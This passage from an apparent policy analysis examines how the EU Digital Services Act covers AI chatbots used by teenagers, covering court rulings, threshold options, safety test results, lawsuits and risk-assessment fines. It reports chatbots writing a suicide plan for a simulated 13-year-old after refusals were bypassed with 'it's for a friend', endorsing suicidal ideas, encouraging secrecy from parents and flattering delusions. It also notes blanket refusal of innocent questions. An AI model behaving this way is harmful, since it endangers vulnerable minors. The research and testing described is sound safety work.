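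The case supports both sides of the argument about the threshold. Some of the gravest allegations against any chatbot concerned a service far too small for the DSA's top tier. Since Article 34 covers privacy and the rights of the child, a systemic risk assessment might also have led the company to consider early on what would happen to teenagers' intimate conversations if the business failed. But a yearly audit and a full compliance department would have been a heavy burden for a company that sold for little more than $32 million, and the company restricted teenagers' use without either.

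### What the courts have decided

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside goods from partner firms. It is a platform only because of the partners' offers, which are information provided by others. Zalando therefore argued that most of its visitors should not count toward the threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*, the company calculated a figure of about 30 million users from the value of sales under its partner programme. The Commission had counted more than 83 million.

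The General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge on 3 September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Because Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen partners' offers from those who had not, the Commission was entitled to treat all visitors as having seen them (Euronews, 2025). Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*).

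The reasoning in the Zalando ruling gives the Commission a useful rule for mixed services, which is that a provider that cannot separate its users must accept the larger number. The rule is less useful for chatbots, because a chatbot's software has to send a search request before it can use the results, so its provider can record which users triggered one. OpenAI evidently does this, since it publishes a figure for those users. The case for counting all ChatGPT users therefore has to rest on the meaning of "search engine" rather than on the ruling.

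Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that 45 million users was the wrong test for an online shop and that the legislature should have used qualitative criteria, or at least a presumption that a provider could rebut. The General Court rejected this argument on 19 November 2025. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before it proposed the DSA, but decided against them because case-by-case assessment could cause legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. The court accepted that explanation and noted that slower designation would have delayed the duties and taken resources from supervision.

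Amazon also pointed out that a platform active in only one member state stays out of the top tier even if much of that country uses it. The court replied that such a platform is less likely to create risks at EU level. Similarly, a service can be used by most teenagers but only a small share of the whole population. But teenagers live in all 27 member states, and Article 34 expressly mentions minors, so the court's reasoning is weaker for an age group than for a country.

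The judgment does not rule out a different threshold. In a field that requires political and economic choices, the court asks only whether the legislature's choice was manifestly inappropriate. It found the 45 million threshold permissible without finding that it was the best one, and it would probably show the same deference to a special threshold for minors.

Both sides have appealed. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February. In May, *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (MLex, 2026) reported that the Commission, although it had won, objected to the court letting Amazon challenge certain DSA provisions in this way.

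Technius, the company behind Stripchat, also challenged the threshold. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) records the General Court's judgment of 14 October 2026, which deals with legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard. The court found that Technius still had an interest in a ruling even though the Commission had ended its designation. A provider can therefore still contest a past designation after its user numbers fall below the threshold.

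The method of counting users came before the court in a dispute over the supervisory fee that providers of designated services pay the Commission each year. The fee has to be proportionate to their user numbers. For the 2023 fees, the Commission doubted that the providers' figures were comparable, so it estimated user numbers itself, using data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each fee decision.

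Meta and TikTok sued the Commission and won. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court agreed that the Commission could use a common method, but held that it had to set the method out in a delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council can oppose. The court also held that "active recipient" must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, whether the Commission is setting a fee or designating a service.

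The ruling does not threaten ChatGPT's designation, because Article 33 allows the Commission to rely on figures from the provider, and OpenAI's figure was far above 45 million. But the ruling makes it harder for the Commission to introduce a general counting rule for chatbots through individual decisions. If the Commission wanted to count conversations without search, the safe course would be to adopt a delegated act.

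The court kept the 2023 fee decision in force while the Commission repaired the legal basis. A Commission spokesperson told PYMNTS that the Commission had 12 months to adopt a delegated act, but under the judgment that period starts only when the ruling becomes final. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported in January that the Commission had appealed. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 31 March, still relied on the 2023 delegated regulation and listed 11 pending fee cases. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reported that some of the newer cases again dispute user metrics.

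### Other ways to draw the line

The Commission cannot create a special test for minors by delegated act. It would have to propose an amendment to Article 33, and the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. The natural time to propose one is during the evaluation of the whole DSA, which the Commission must complete by 17 November 2027.

The simplest amendment would add a lower user threshold for minors, either as a fixed number or as a share of the age group. A fixed number would be easier to apply, while a share would adjust as the age group grew or shrank. Either version would extend Amazon's point about single countries to age groups, although Amazon wanted fewer duties. If reaching 10% of the population makes a service systemic, reaching 10% of the EU's teenagers, or 2.4 million people, could do the same.

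Such a threshold would cover additional general-purpose chatbots. If the Austrian survey's shares for Gemini (23%) and Copilot (11%) held for all EU teenagers, they would amount to about 5.5 million and 2.6 million users, though monthly use must be lower. But the threshold would probably still miss companion chatbots. Even if all of the estimated 1.2 million teenagers who use AI for companionship used the same service, it would have only half the teenage users needed. The legislature would have to set the threshold at 1% of the age group to cover a companion chatbot with 240,000 teenage users, and that would also cover many ordinary games and apps.

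A provider could estimate its proportion of minors from a survey, which would answer the objection that providers would have to check every user's age to find out whether the rule applied. Checking everyone's age would fit poorly with recital 77, which does not require tracking, and with Article 28, which does not oblige platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor. Suppose a service has 10 million users and a random sample of 2,000 finds that 24% are teenagers. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the true number is probably between 2.2 and 2.6 million. The provider could dispute whether it had crossed a threshold of 2.4 million, but a service with four million teenagers could not. Recruiting a representative sample of teenagers is harder than this calculation suggests, and after the TikTok ruling the Commission would need to put the method in a delegated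 act.

A provider might also prefer not to know how many of its users are minors. The legislature could adapt the approach in the Zalando ruling and count every user as a minor unless the provider can show otherwise. Providers would then gain nothing from not knowing, but the rule would also push them towards checking every user's age.

Designating more services would also raise costs. The European Commission spent €42.6 million in 2025 on supervisory work covered by provider fees, or roughly €1.8 million for each of the about two dozen services designated at the time. Providers would also have to pay for audits and compliance. These costs would be significant for a company of Character.AI's size, but a lighter set of duties for smaller services would address this problem better than a full exemption.

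A risk-based designation would depend on what a service does instead of how many people it reaches. Amazon and a German trade association, bevh, argued for qualitative criteria in court, hoping to take low-risk shops out of the top tier. Such criteria could also bring high-risk chatbots into that tier. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, offer a possible starting point. They criticise the AI Act for tying systemic risk mainly to the computing power used in training, which can miss smaller systems. Their criteria are the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual cases, irreversibility, and the complexity that lets failures spread.

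The Commission's old objection about legal certainty applies fully if qualitative criteria replace the 45 million user threshold, but is weaker if they supplement it. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant technology companies, already combines the two approaches. Companies above certain figures are presumed to be covered, and the Commission can designate others after an investigation. A similar power in the DSA would let the Commission add a small chatbot in a reasoned decision without changing how large services are treated. But the process would be slow, and the product might change or the company might go bankrupt before the Commission finished.

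The word "systemic" is another obstacle. In the Amazon case, the court took it to mean risks that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. Hacker and colleagues also look for large-scale harm. A companion chatbot that seriously harms a few hundred teenagers may not meet either description. That is a reason to give such services ordinary child protection duties instead of widening the top tier to include them.

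The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires every user-to-user and search service within its scope, whatever its size, to carry out a children's access assessment. The provider first asks whether children can use the service, and may answer no only if it uses age assurance that normally keeps them out. If they can, it asks whether a significant number of children do use it, or whether it is the kind of service likely to attract them. If either is true, the provider must assess the risks to children and protect them. A provider that concludes that children are not likely to use its service must repeat the access assessment at least once a year. A provider that fails to carry out the assessment has the same duties as if children were likely to use the service.

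The three approaches give different results for the invented services and for a companion chatbot that 2% of EU teenagers use.

| Service | Minors in the EU | 45 million users | 10% of teenagers | UK-style assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million users, half of them minors | 20 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 46 million users, 1% of them minors | 460,000 | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
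| Companion chatbot used only by teenagers | 480,000 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

To adopt the UK approach, the EU would have to amend the DSA so that Article 28, or a similar duty, applied to search engines and chatbots as well as platforms. Small firms would object most, since the DSA now exempts them from Article 28. But a few developers can build a companion chatbot on another company's model and attract a large teenage audience, so the number of employees is not a reliable measure of risk. An access assessment can also be short, and a small firm whose product clearly does not attract children would have little more to do.

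"Significant number" is vaguer than 45 million, and providers could reasonably complain that it leaves them unsure whether they are covered. Ofcom, the UK regulator, has advised that even a relatively small number of children can be significant, so a cautious provider would assume that it is covered. This uncertainty is easier to accept for a basic duty to protect children than for a yearly outside audit, which the UK Act does not require. The EU could therefore keep the 45 million threshold for audits and the other expensive duties, and use an access assessment to decide which services must examine their risks to minors.

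## What is known about the risks of chatbots to teenagers

Providers that must assess their risks to minors under Article 34 need evidence, but the published evidence on chatbots is uneven. Most of it comes from tests in which adults or software pose as teenagers. These tests show what a chatbot can say to a 14-year-old, but not how often real 14-year-olds get such replies, because the testers choose the prompts. Surveys cover real teenagers, but if lonely teenagers use chatbots more, researchers cannot tell from a survey whether chatbot use caused the loneliness or resulted from it. A randomised trial could test whether chatbots cause harm, but researchers cannot ethically expose teenagers to replies that they expect to be harmful. The companies have records of real conversations but publish only a few totals.

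Providers replace their models several times a year, so a failure found in 2025 is evidence about current products only if later tests reproduce it.

### Self-harm, eating disorders and drugs

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test in which its researchers used three ChatGPT accounts to pose as 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the researchers sent 20 prompts from each account, and within 65 minutes ChatGPT had written a suicide plan. They then sent all 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's API, which connects other software directly to a model, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. ChatGPT refused some requests, but the researchers easily got around this by saying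 that the question was for a friend or a presentation. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and reported in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (PBS, 2025) that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave a detailed, personalised plan.

CCDH chose prompts on dangerous subjects, so the 53% figure doesn't measure how likely a teenager is to get a harmful answer. The prompts also went through the API, which skips many of the filters and account settings in the ChatGPT app. The figure describes ChatGPT as it was in mid-2025.

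OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated GPT-5 met the company's own standard in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT again between 25 August and 28 September 2026, after OpenAI had introduced special settings for users under 18. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of these referrals.

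OpenAI said that the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests did not accurately reflect the company's protections, according to a Reuters report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI's specific objection concerned alerts to parents, not ChatGPT's replies. The institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed with one another. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* page discloses that the institute takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates.

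The broadest test of current models is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers worked with 12 clinicians to write 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and the researchers varied its behavior, such as whether it accepted help or kept pressing after a refusal. They ran 32,555 conversations with 18 model configurations. In about half of them, they added instructions saying that the user was a teenager and that the model should put safety first.

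| Failure | No added instructions | Instructions for a teenage user |
|---|---|---|
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not checking for suicidal intent and injury after recent self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence or not reducing it | 54% | 15% |
| Entering a romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |
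| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The instructions worked well against behaviour they explicitly prohibited, but did not improve how the models responded to indirect signs of suicide risk. A possible explanation comes from the nine models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, where noticing a risk made little difference unless the model also planned what to do about it. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noticed the risk but did not plan every necessary step, and 14% when it planned them all. When a model deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help.

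Without added instructions, the models' failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting, which may not be available in the free versions of chatbots that most of the young people interviewed by EU Kids Online used.

The rates in the table overstate the risk in a single conversation, because a model failed a scenario if it failed in any version of it. In individual conversations in which the teenager accepted or declined help, the overall failure rate was 20% to 24% without the instructions and about 13% with them. The grading is also uncertain. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the replies, including its own. On the replies that both it and a majority of clinicians graded, their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three clinicians who reviewed each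 conversation agreed with one another less than that.

Companion chatbots responded to adolescent health concerns much less appropriately than general assistants in a 2025 study. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) held three conversations with each of 25 popular chatbots, one each about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians graded the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companion chatbots' responses. General assistants referred the user to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, while companion chatbots did so in 11%. The sample is small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap matters for the DSA because companion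 chatbots are the products most likely to fall outside its top tier.

In their review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no study of whether young people use the crisis lines that chatbots recommend, so a high referral rate does not prove that a chatbot keeps anyone safe. In interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none had contacted a crisis line after a referral, and some had found the referral distressing. The reviewers work for Crisis Text Line, which runs such a service with human staff. They also count refusing to discuss suicide at all as a failure, including when a pupil asks an innocent factual question. A provider that measured only dangerous replies could improve its score by refusing more often, without helping anyone.

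### How often users are in crisis

OpenAI is the main source of figures on real conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and OpenAI did not break the figures down by age.

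According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI was claiming more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, and 0.15% of them would be about 1.5 million people. If half of the EU's roughly 24 million teenagers used ChatGPT weekly and the same rate applied to them, about 18,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal intent each week. The true number could be several times higher or lower, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the rate among teenagers.

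Even OpenAI can only estimate how many users show such signs, because rare events are hard to detect. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show them, and a detector catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 5,000 by mistake, so only about one alert in five would be right. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

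### Sexual content and role play

Large general chatbots now appear to refuse explicit requests fairly reliably. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play in the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 tests. Mock and colleagues recorded few romantic or sexual failures when a model had information that the user was a teenager, but without that information, the models failed in about a quarter of the relevant scenarios. A 14-year-old who has registered as an adult may therefore get much weaker protection.

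Evidence on companion chatbots is more worrying but older. Mock and colleagues cite an investigation published in 2025 by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, in which adult researchers used Character.AI accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. Characters encouraged some of the supposed children to hide relationships from their parents. The results predate Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s, so they no longer reflect what the company officially offers minors.

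Other companion services may not have changed. Of the 15 that Brewster and colleagues examined, nine set a minimum age of 18, but only five had a standard procedure for checking age, even though asking for a date of birth counted as one. The sample excluded services with pornographic content, where the risk of sexual conversations is presumably highest.

### Emotional dependence

A teenager might come to prefer a chatbot to friends or parents because it is always available and rarely objects to anything. Mock and colleagues found that when a simulated teenager turned down help from other people, the models' failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the added instructions and by 1.6 points with them. But many of the improved replies met the standard only in part, and the share of partly adequate responses rose from 42% to 67%.

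OpenAI also reported in 2025 that its updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute still found that ChatGPT talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. Both results can be true, because a chatbot can sound friendly while advising the user to talk to someone else.

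None of this shows that teenagers become dependent, which would require following the same teenagers over months and comparing them with others who were similar at the start. Mock and colleagues cite research that found attachment-like experiences among adolescents who use companion chatbots, but they say it is unclear how widespread these are or what they lead to. They also cite experiments in which emotionally supportive conversations with AI changed how much people preferred its company. A change in preference after an experiment does not show that teenagers would stop seeing friends.

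Provider figures suggest that heavy use is uncommon. In its first report on teenage users, published in October 2026, OpenAI said they used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average and that under 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to 凤凰网. These figures are reassuring about the typical user, but 2% of 12 million teenagers would be 240,000, and an average reveals little about the small group most likely to be at risk. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

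### Flattery and delusions

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which replies are better, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. This can make chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they tend to confirm whatever the user believes. Sycophancy can be harmful when a teenager describes a plan to run away or a belief that strangers are reading their thoughts.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested 10 therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers who proposed harmful ideas. One was a girl who wanted to join her AI friends in eternity. Zuromski and colleagues report that three of the 10 chatbots supported her, apparently without recognising a reference to suicide. A sample of 10 is too small to give a reliable rate, but the result shows that the failure occurs in products on the market.

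For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. All four missed signs of hallucinations, paranoid thinking and mania. They did well in short exchanges with explicit statements, but much worse in long conversations where symptoms emerged gradually. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down in long conversations. Two months after CCDH's test, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

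On delusions, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27%. The conversations were not specifically with teenagers. An improvement that large is probably real, although OpenAI wrote the standard, selected the conversations and ran the automated grading. In a separate comparison, clinicians OpenAI asked to judge replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

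### Health advice and support

Much of the research on health advice measures whether a chatbot oversteps its role rather than whether its advice is correct. Even with instructions for a teenage user, the models Mock and colleagues tested failed the criteria against diagnosing mental and physical health conditions in 60% and 66% of relevant scenarios, respectively. A reply that correctly suggested an anxiety disorder and recommended seeing a doctor could still fail. More troublingly, when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures on medication advice rose by 9.7 percentage points without the instructions and by 7.7 points with them.

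Teenagers can also get AI health advice without opening a chatbot. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search* summarises tests that the Youth AI Safety Institute published in July 2026. In those tests, Google's AI Overview and AI Mode repeatedly missed signs of a crisis, endorsed disordered eating and gave wrong answers.

*How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* examines chatbot replies about eating, weight and appearance. It describes its transcripts as snapshots because a chatbot's replies vary. A transcript can therefore prove that a bad reply is possible, but not that the next teenager will get a good one.

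Chatbots may also help. In Brewster and colleagues' tests, the paediatricians gave 93% of general assistants' responses the top rating for empathy. A teenager who would otherwise tell nobody may be better off with an understanding reply and a phone number. According to Zuromski and colleagues, text-message crisis services staffed by people reduce short-term distress, but there is not enough evidence that they reduce suicidal behaviour. Nobody has shown that chatbots have the same effect on distress.

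Controlled trials exist for chatbots built to improve health. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pools studies of such programmes for adolescents and young adults. It also cites a trial whose participants often found the chatbot's content irrelevant or too generic. Any benefits of these programmes do not necessarily extend to ChatGPT, a different product that teenagers use without supervision.

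An app marketed for mental health is not necessarily safe either. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* gave Wysa, a popular therapy app, its worst rating because the app missed psychiatric emergencies and had no human oversight. Common Sense Media also found safer designs that other companies could adopt.

### Learning

Schoolwork is one of the most common uses of chatbots, so even a small effect on learning would reach many teenagers. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) states that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a single week. This category is broad and would include asking for a train time, and the figure does not measure what teenagers learn.

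The Youth AI Safety Institute asked ChatGPT to complete homework uploaded from two teenage accounts. Before OpenAI introduced its settings for teenagers, ChatGPT finished about 80% of the assignments. Afterwards, it usually suggested its tutoring mode first, but it finished all 80 assignments when that mode was switched off. A pupil can therefore easily avoid the work, although some pupils may use a finished answer to check their own.

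Researchers have to test pupils later, without the chatbot, to find out whether using it makes them learn less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey and published the results in 2025. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. The experiment supports the claim that using the chatbot caused the lower exam scores, but it covered only one subject and one older model over a few lessons. It also suggests that the product's design matters more than whether pupils use AI at all.

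### The lawsuits

Families in the United States have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers. Their complaints quote real conversations, which almost no published study does, but each includes only the excerpts the plaintiffs chose. No court has found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths.

The best-known suit against Character.AI concerns a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother alleged that the company had designed a dangerous product and failed to protect him. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so the claims never went to trial.

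The parents of a 16-year-old who died in 2025 sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from telling them about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon that April. The boy had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The complaint alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, raised dark existential ideas without prompting, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he wrote about suicide.

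As of 1 December 2026, the Lebanese case was one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI before a judge in San Francisco. The suits mainly allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that putting emotional intimacy before safety is a design defect.

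The allegations are useful for a risk assessment even before a court rules on them, because they describe a pattern that short tests can miss, in which a teenager starts by using a chatbot for homework and the conversations become more intimate over months. They cannot show how common this pattern is, because families have no reason to sue when a chatbot has helped their child.

### What nobody outside the companies can measure

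Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots about suicide risk. Outsiders can measure some of the time teenagers spend using chatbots. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports on a study that recorded app use among 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17, of whom 31.9% had used a generative AI app. But such records don't show whether a teenager who opened ChatGPT discussed schoolwork or self-harm.

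Several quantities that a risk assessment needs therefore depend on data that only the provider has:

- The share of teenage users who show signs of suicidal intent, an eating disorder or heavy emotional reliance, by age, country and language. OpenAI's published rates cover all ages together.
- How often teenagers receive harmful replies in real use. Testers can count bad replies to their own prompts, but they do not know how often teenagers send similar ones.
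- The number of missed crises and false alarms. OpenAI can check samples of the conversations that its detectors flagged and of those that they did not.
- How many minors have accounts that treat them as adults. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13, and the accounts never switched to the teenage settings.
- How risk is distributed among heavy users, including how long their conversations last and whether they return to the same subject over weeks.

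Unlike outsiders, a provider can also compare two versions of its product by giving them to randomly chosen groups of users. The company would know within weeks if one version produced fewer late-night conversations or more clicks on a crisis line. It is harder, even for the company, to learn what happens after a teenager closes the app. OpenAI can record that ChatGPT displayed a helpline number, but finding out whether the teenager called it or told a parent would require following up with the teenagers themselves.

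## How a yearly risk assessment is done and what the Commission accepts

OpenAI will need its records of real conversations, which outside researchers lack, to assess ChatGPT's risks under Article 34. The article lists the harms to look for and the parts of the service to examine, but it doesn't prescribe how to measure either. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which the national coordinators and the Commission work together, publishes a yearly overview of systemic risks but states that nothing in it is guidance for complying with Article 34. The best evidence of what the Commission will accept is therefore its objections to other companies' assessments.

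### What Article 34 requires

The article sorts systemic risks into four groups. All four can arise when a teenager uses a chatbot.

| Group in Article 34 | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | A pupil obtains a fake intimate image of a classmate |
| Fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child | The memory function stores a 14-year-old's account of an illness and uses it months later |
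| Civic discourse, elections and public security | A 16-year-old Austrian, who is old enough to vote, gets the wrong polling date |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | A reply encourages a 15-year-old to hide self-harm from a parent |

The DSA defines illegal content as "any information" that breaks EU or national law. Unlike the definition of content moderation, this one does not depend on who supplied the information, so a chatbot's own reply can be illegal content.

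The groups overlap, and reducing a risk in one can increase a risk in another. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide lowers one risk to minors but restricts their access to information. Google's 2025 assessment, which the European Board for Digital Services quotes, lists disproportionate limits on minors' access to Search among the risks to their rights.

For each risk, the provider must examine whether these parts of the service contribute to it: recommender systems and other relevant algorithms, content moderation, the terms of use and their enforcement, advertising, and the handling of data. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service and differences between regions and languages. For example, a filter that recognises a cry for help in English may miss an equivalent one in Slovene.

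The assessment must be specific to the service and consider the severity and probability of each risk. Recital 79 gives three signs of severity: how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The DSA has no scale for combining severity with probability. Companies usually make their own, often rating the "inherent" risk before safeguards and the "residual" risk after them.

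Recital 90 adds that providers should use the best available scientific evidence and test their assumptions with the groups most affected, which for ChatGPT would include teenagers. The European Board for Digital Services reports that companies mention round tables, focus groups and research partnerships, but cautions that mentioning a consultation does not make it meaningful.

Providers must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission or the national coordinator on request. For a chatbot, test prompts and transcripts may not be enough, because if OpenAI has since retired the model, nobody can repeat the test unless the company kept a working copy. Article 34 does not clearly require it to keep one.

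### What makes a risk systemic

The DSA does not define "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues compare it with two EU laws that do. In financial law, a systemic risk is a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the wider economy. The classic case is a bank run in which one bank's failure brings down others. In the AI Act, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread into the products that other firms build on those models.

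Bad advice to 15-year-olds about self-harm would probably meet neither definition. It doesn't set off a chain of failures, and older models give such advice too, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The code of practice under the AI Act, which model providers can sign, specifies four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It is much easier to argue that such advice is a systemic risk under the DSA, because Article 34 names minors and mental well-being.

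Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does. Their own framework includes failures of a single widely used model, because its errors recur wherever people use it. ChatGPT fits that description well. But they also report the main criticism of the DSA's open list, that it lets political pressure and negotiation between regulators and companies determine what "systemic" means. Lawyers, engineers and social scientists may each model the same risk differently, and the law provides no principled way to choose between their results.

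A provider could exploit this vagueness by arguing that only a few teenagers discuss self-harm, but Article 34 sets no minimum number of victims. In the Amazon case, the General Court gave that argument some support by describing systemic risks as risks that could affect a significant part of the population, though it was explaining why the threshold depends on size. A workable test is whether the harm comes from how the service works and would recur among its users. A tendency to miss signs of suicide risk in long conversations would therefore count as systemic, unlike a single strange reply that nobody can reproduce.

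### The final decisions on Temu and AliExpress

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA's rules on risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and did not properly examine how its recommender systems and its payments to influencers could spread those products.

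The Commission showed the underestimate partly through mystery shopping. An independent testing organisation bought products on its behalf, and a very high percentage of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limit or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities.

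Chargers and baby toys are not a random sample of what Temu sells, so these tests could not show what share of products on the whole site were illegal. The Commission still accepted them, together with other evidence, as proof that Temu's estimate was too low. OpenAI should expect the Commission to treat tests in which adults pose as teenagers the same way, even though their prompts are not a random sample either. The Commission criticised Temu for neglecting public reports and testing, and OpenAI would repeat that fault if it ignored the published tests when assessing ChatGPT. OpenAI could still dispute the results by producing better figures of its own.

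Temu called the fine disproportionate. It also said that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). That may be true, but it did not help Temu, because the duty is to assess the risks properly each year. A chatbot provider that replaces its models every few months could make the same argument about almost any assessment, but it would probably fail too.

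The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a second final decision on 20 July, this time covering both the assessment and the measures against illegal products. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), AliExpress relied on a single indicator that could not show whether its moderation kept illegal products off the site or stopped them from returning in a similar form. It also overstated how well its detection worked and did not realistically compare the number of human moderators with the amount of material they had to review. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and told Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, that it ignored the company's "sound risk management framework".

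The point about moderators also applies to chatbots. Suppose a detector flags 15,000 users a week for possible self-harm and each case takes a reviewer ten minutes. Reviewing them would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 67 full-time reviewers, not counting any extra staff needed to cover different languages. An assessment that counted human review as a safeguard would have to show that the provider had enough reviewers to do this work.

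### The provisional findings on TikTok and Meta

The Commission's findings most relevant to chatbot risks concern teenagers' well-being on social media. They are provisional, and the companies can inspect the Commission's file and reply before it decides.

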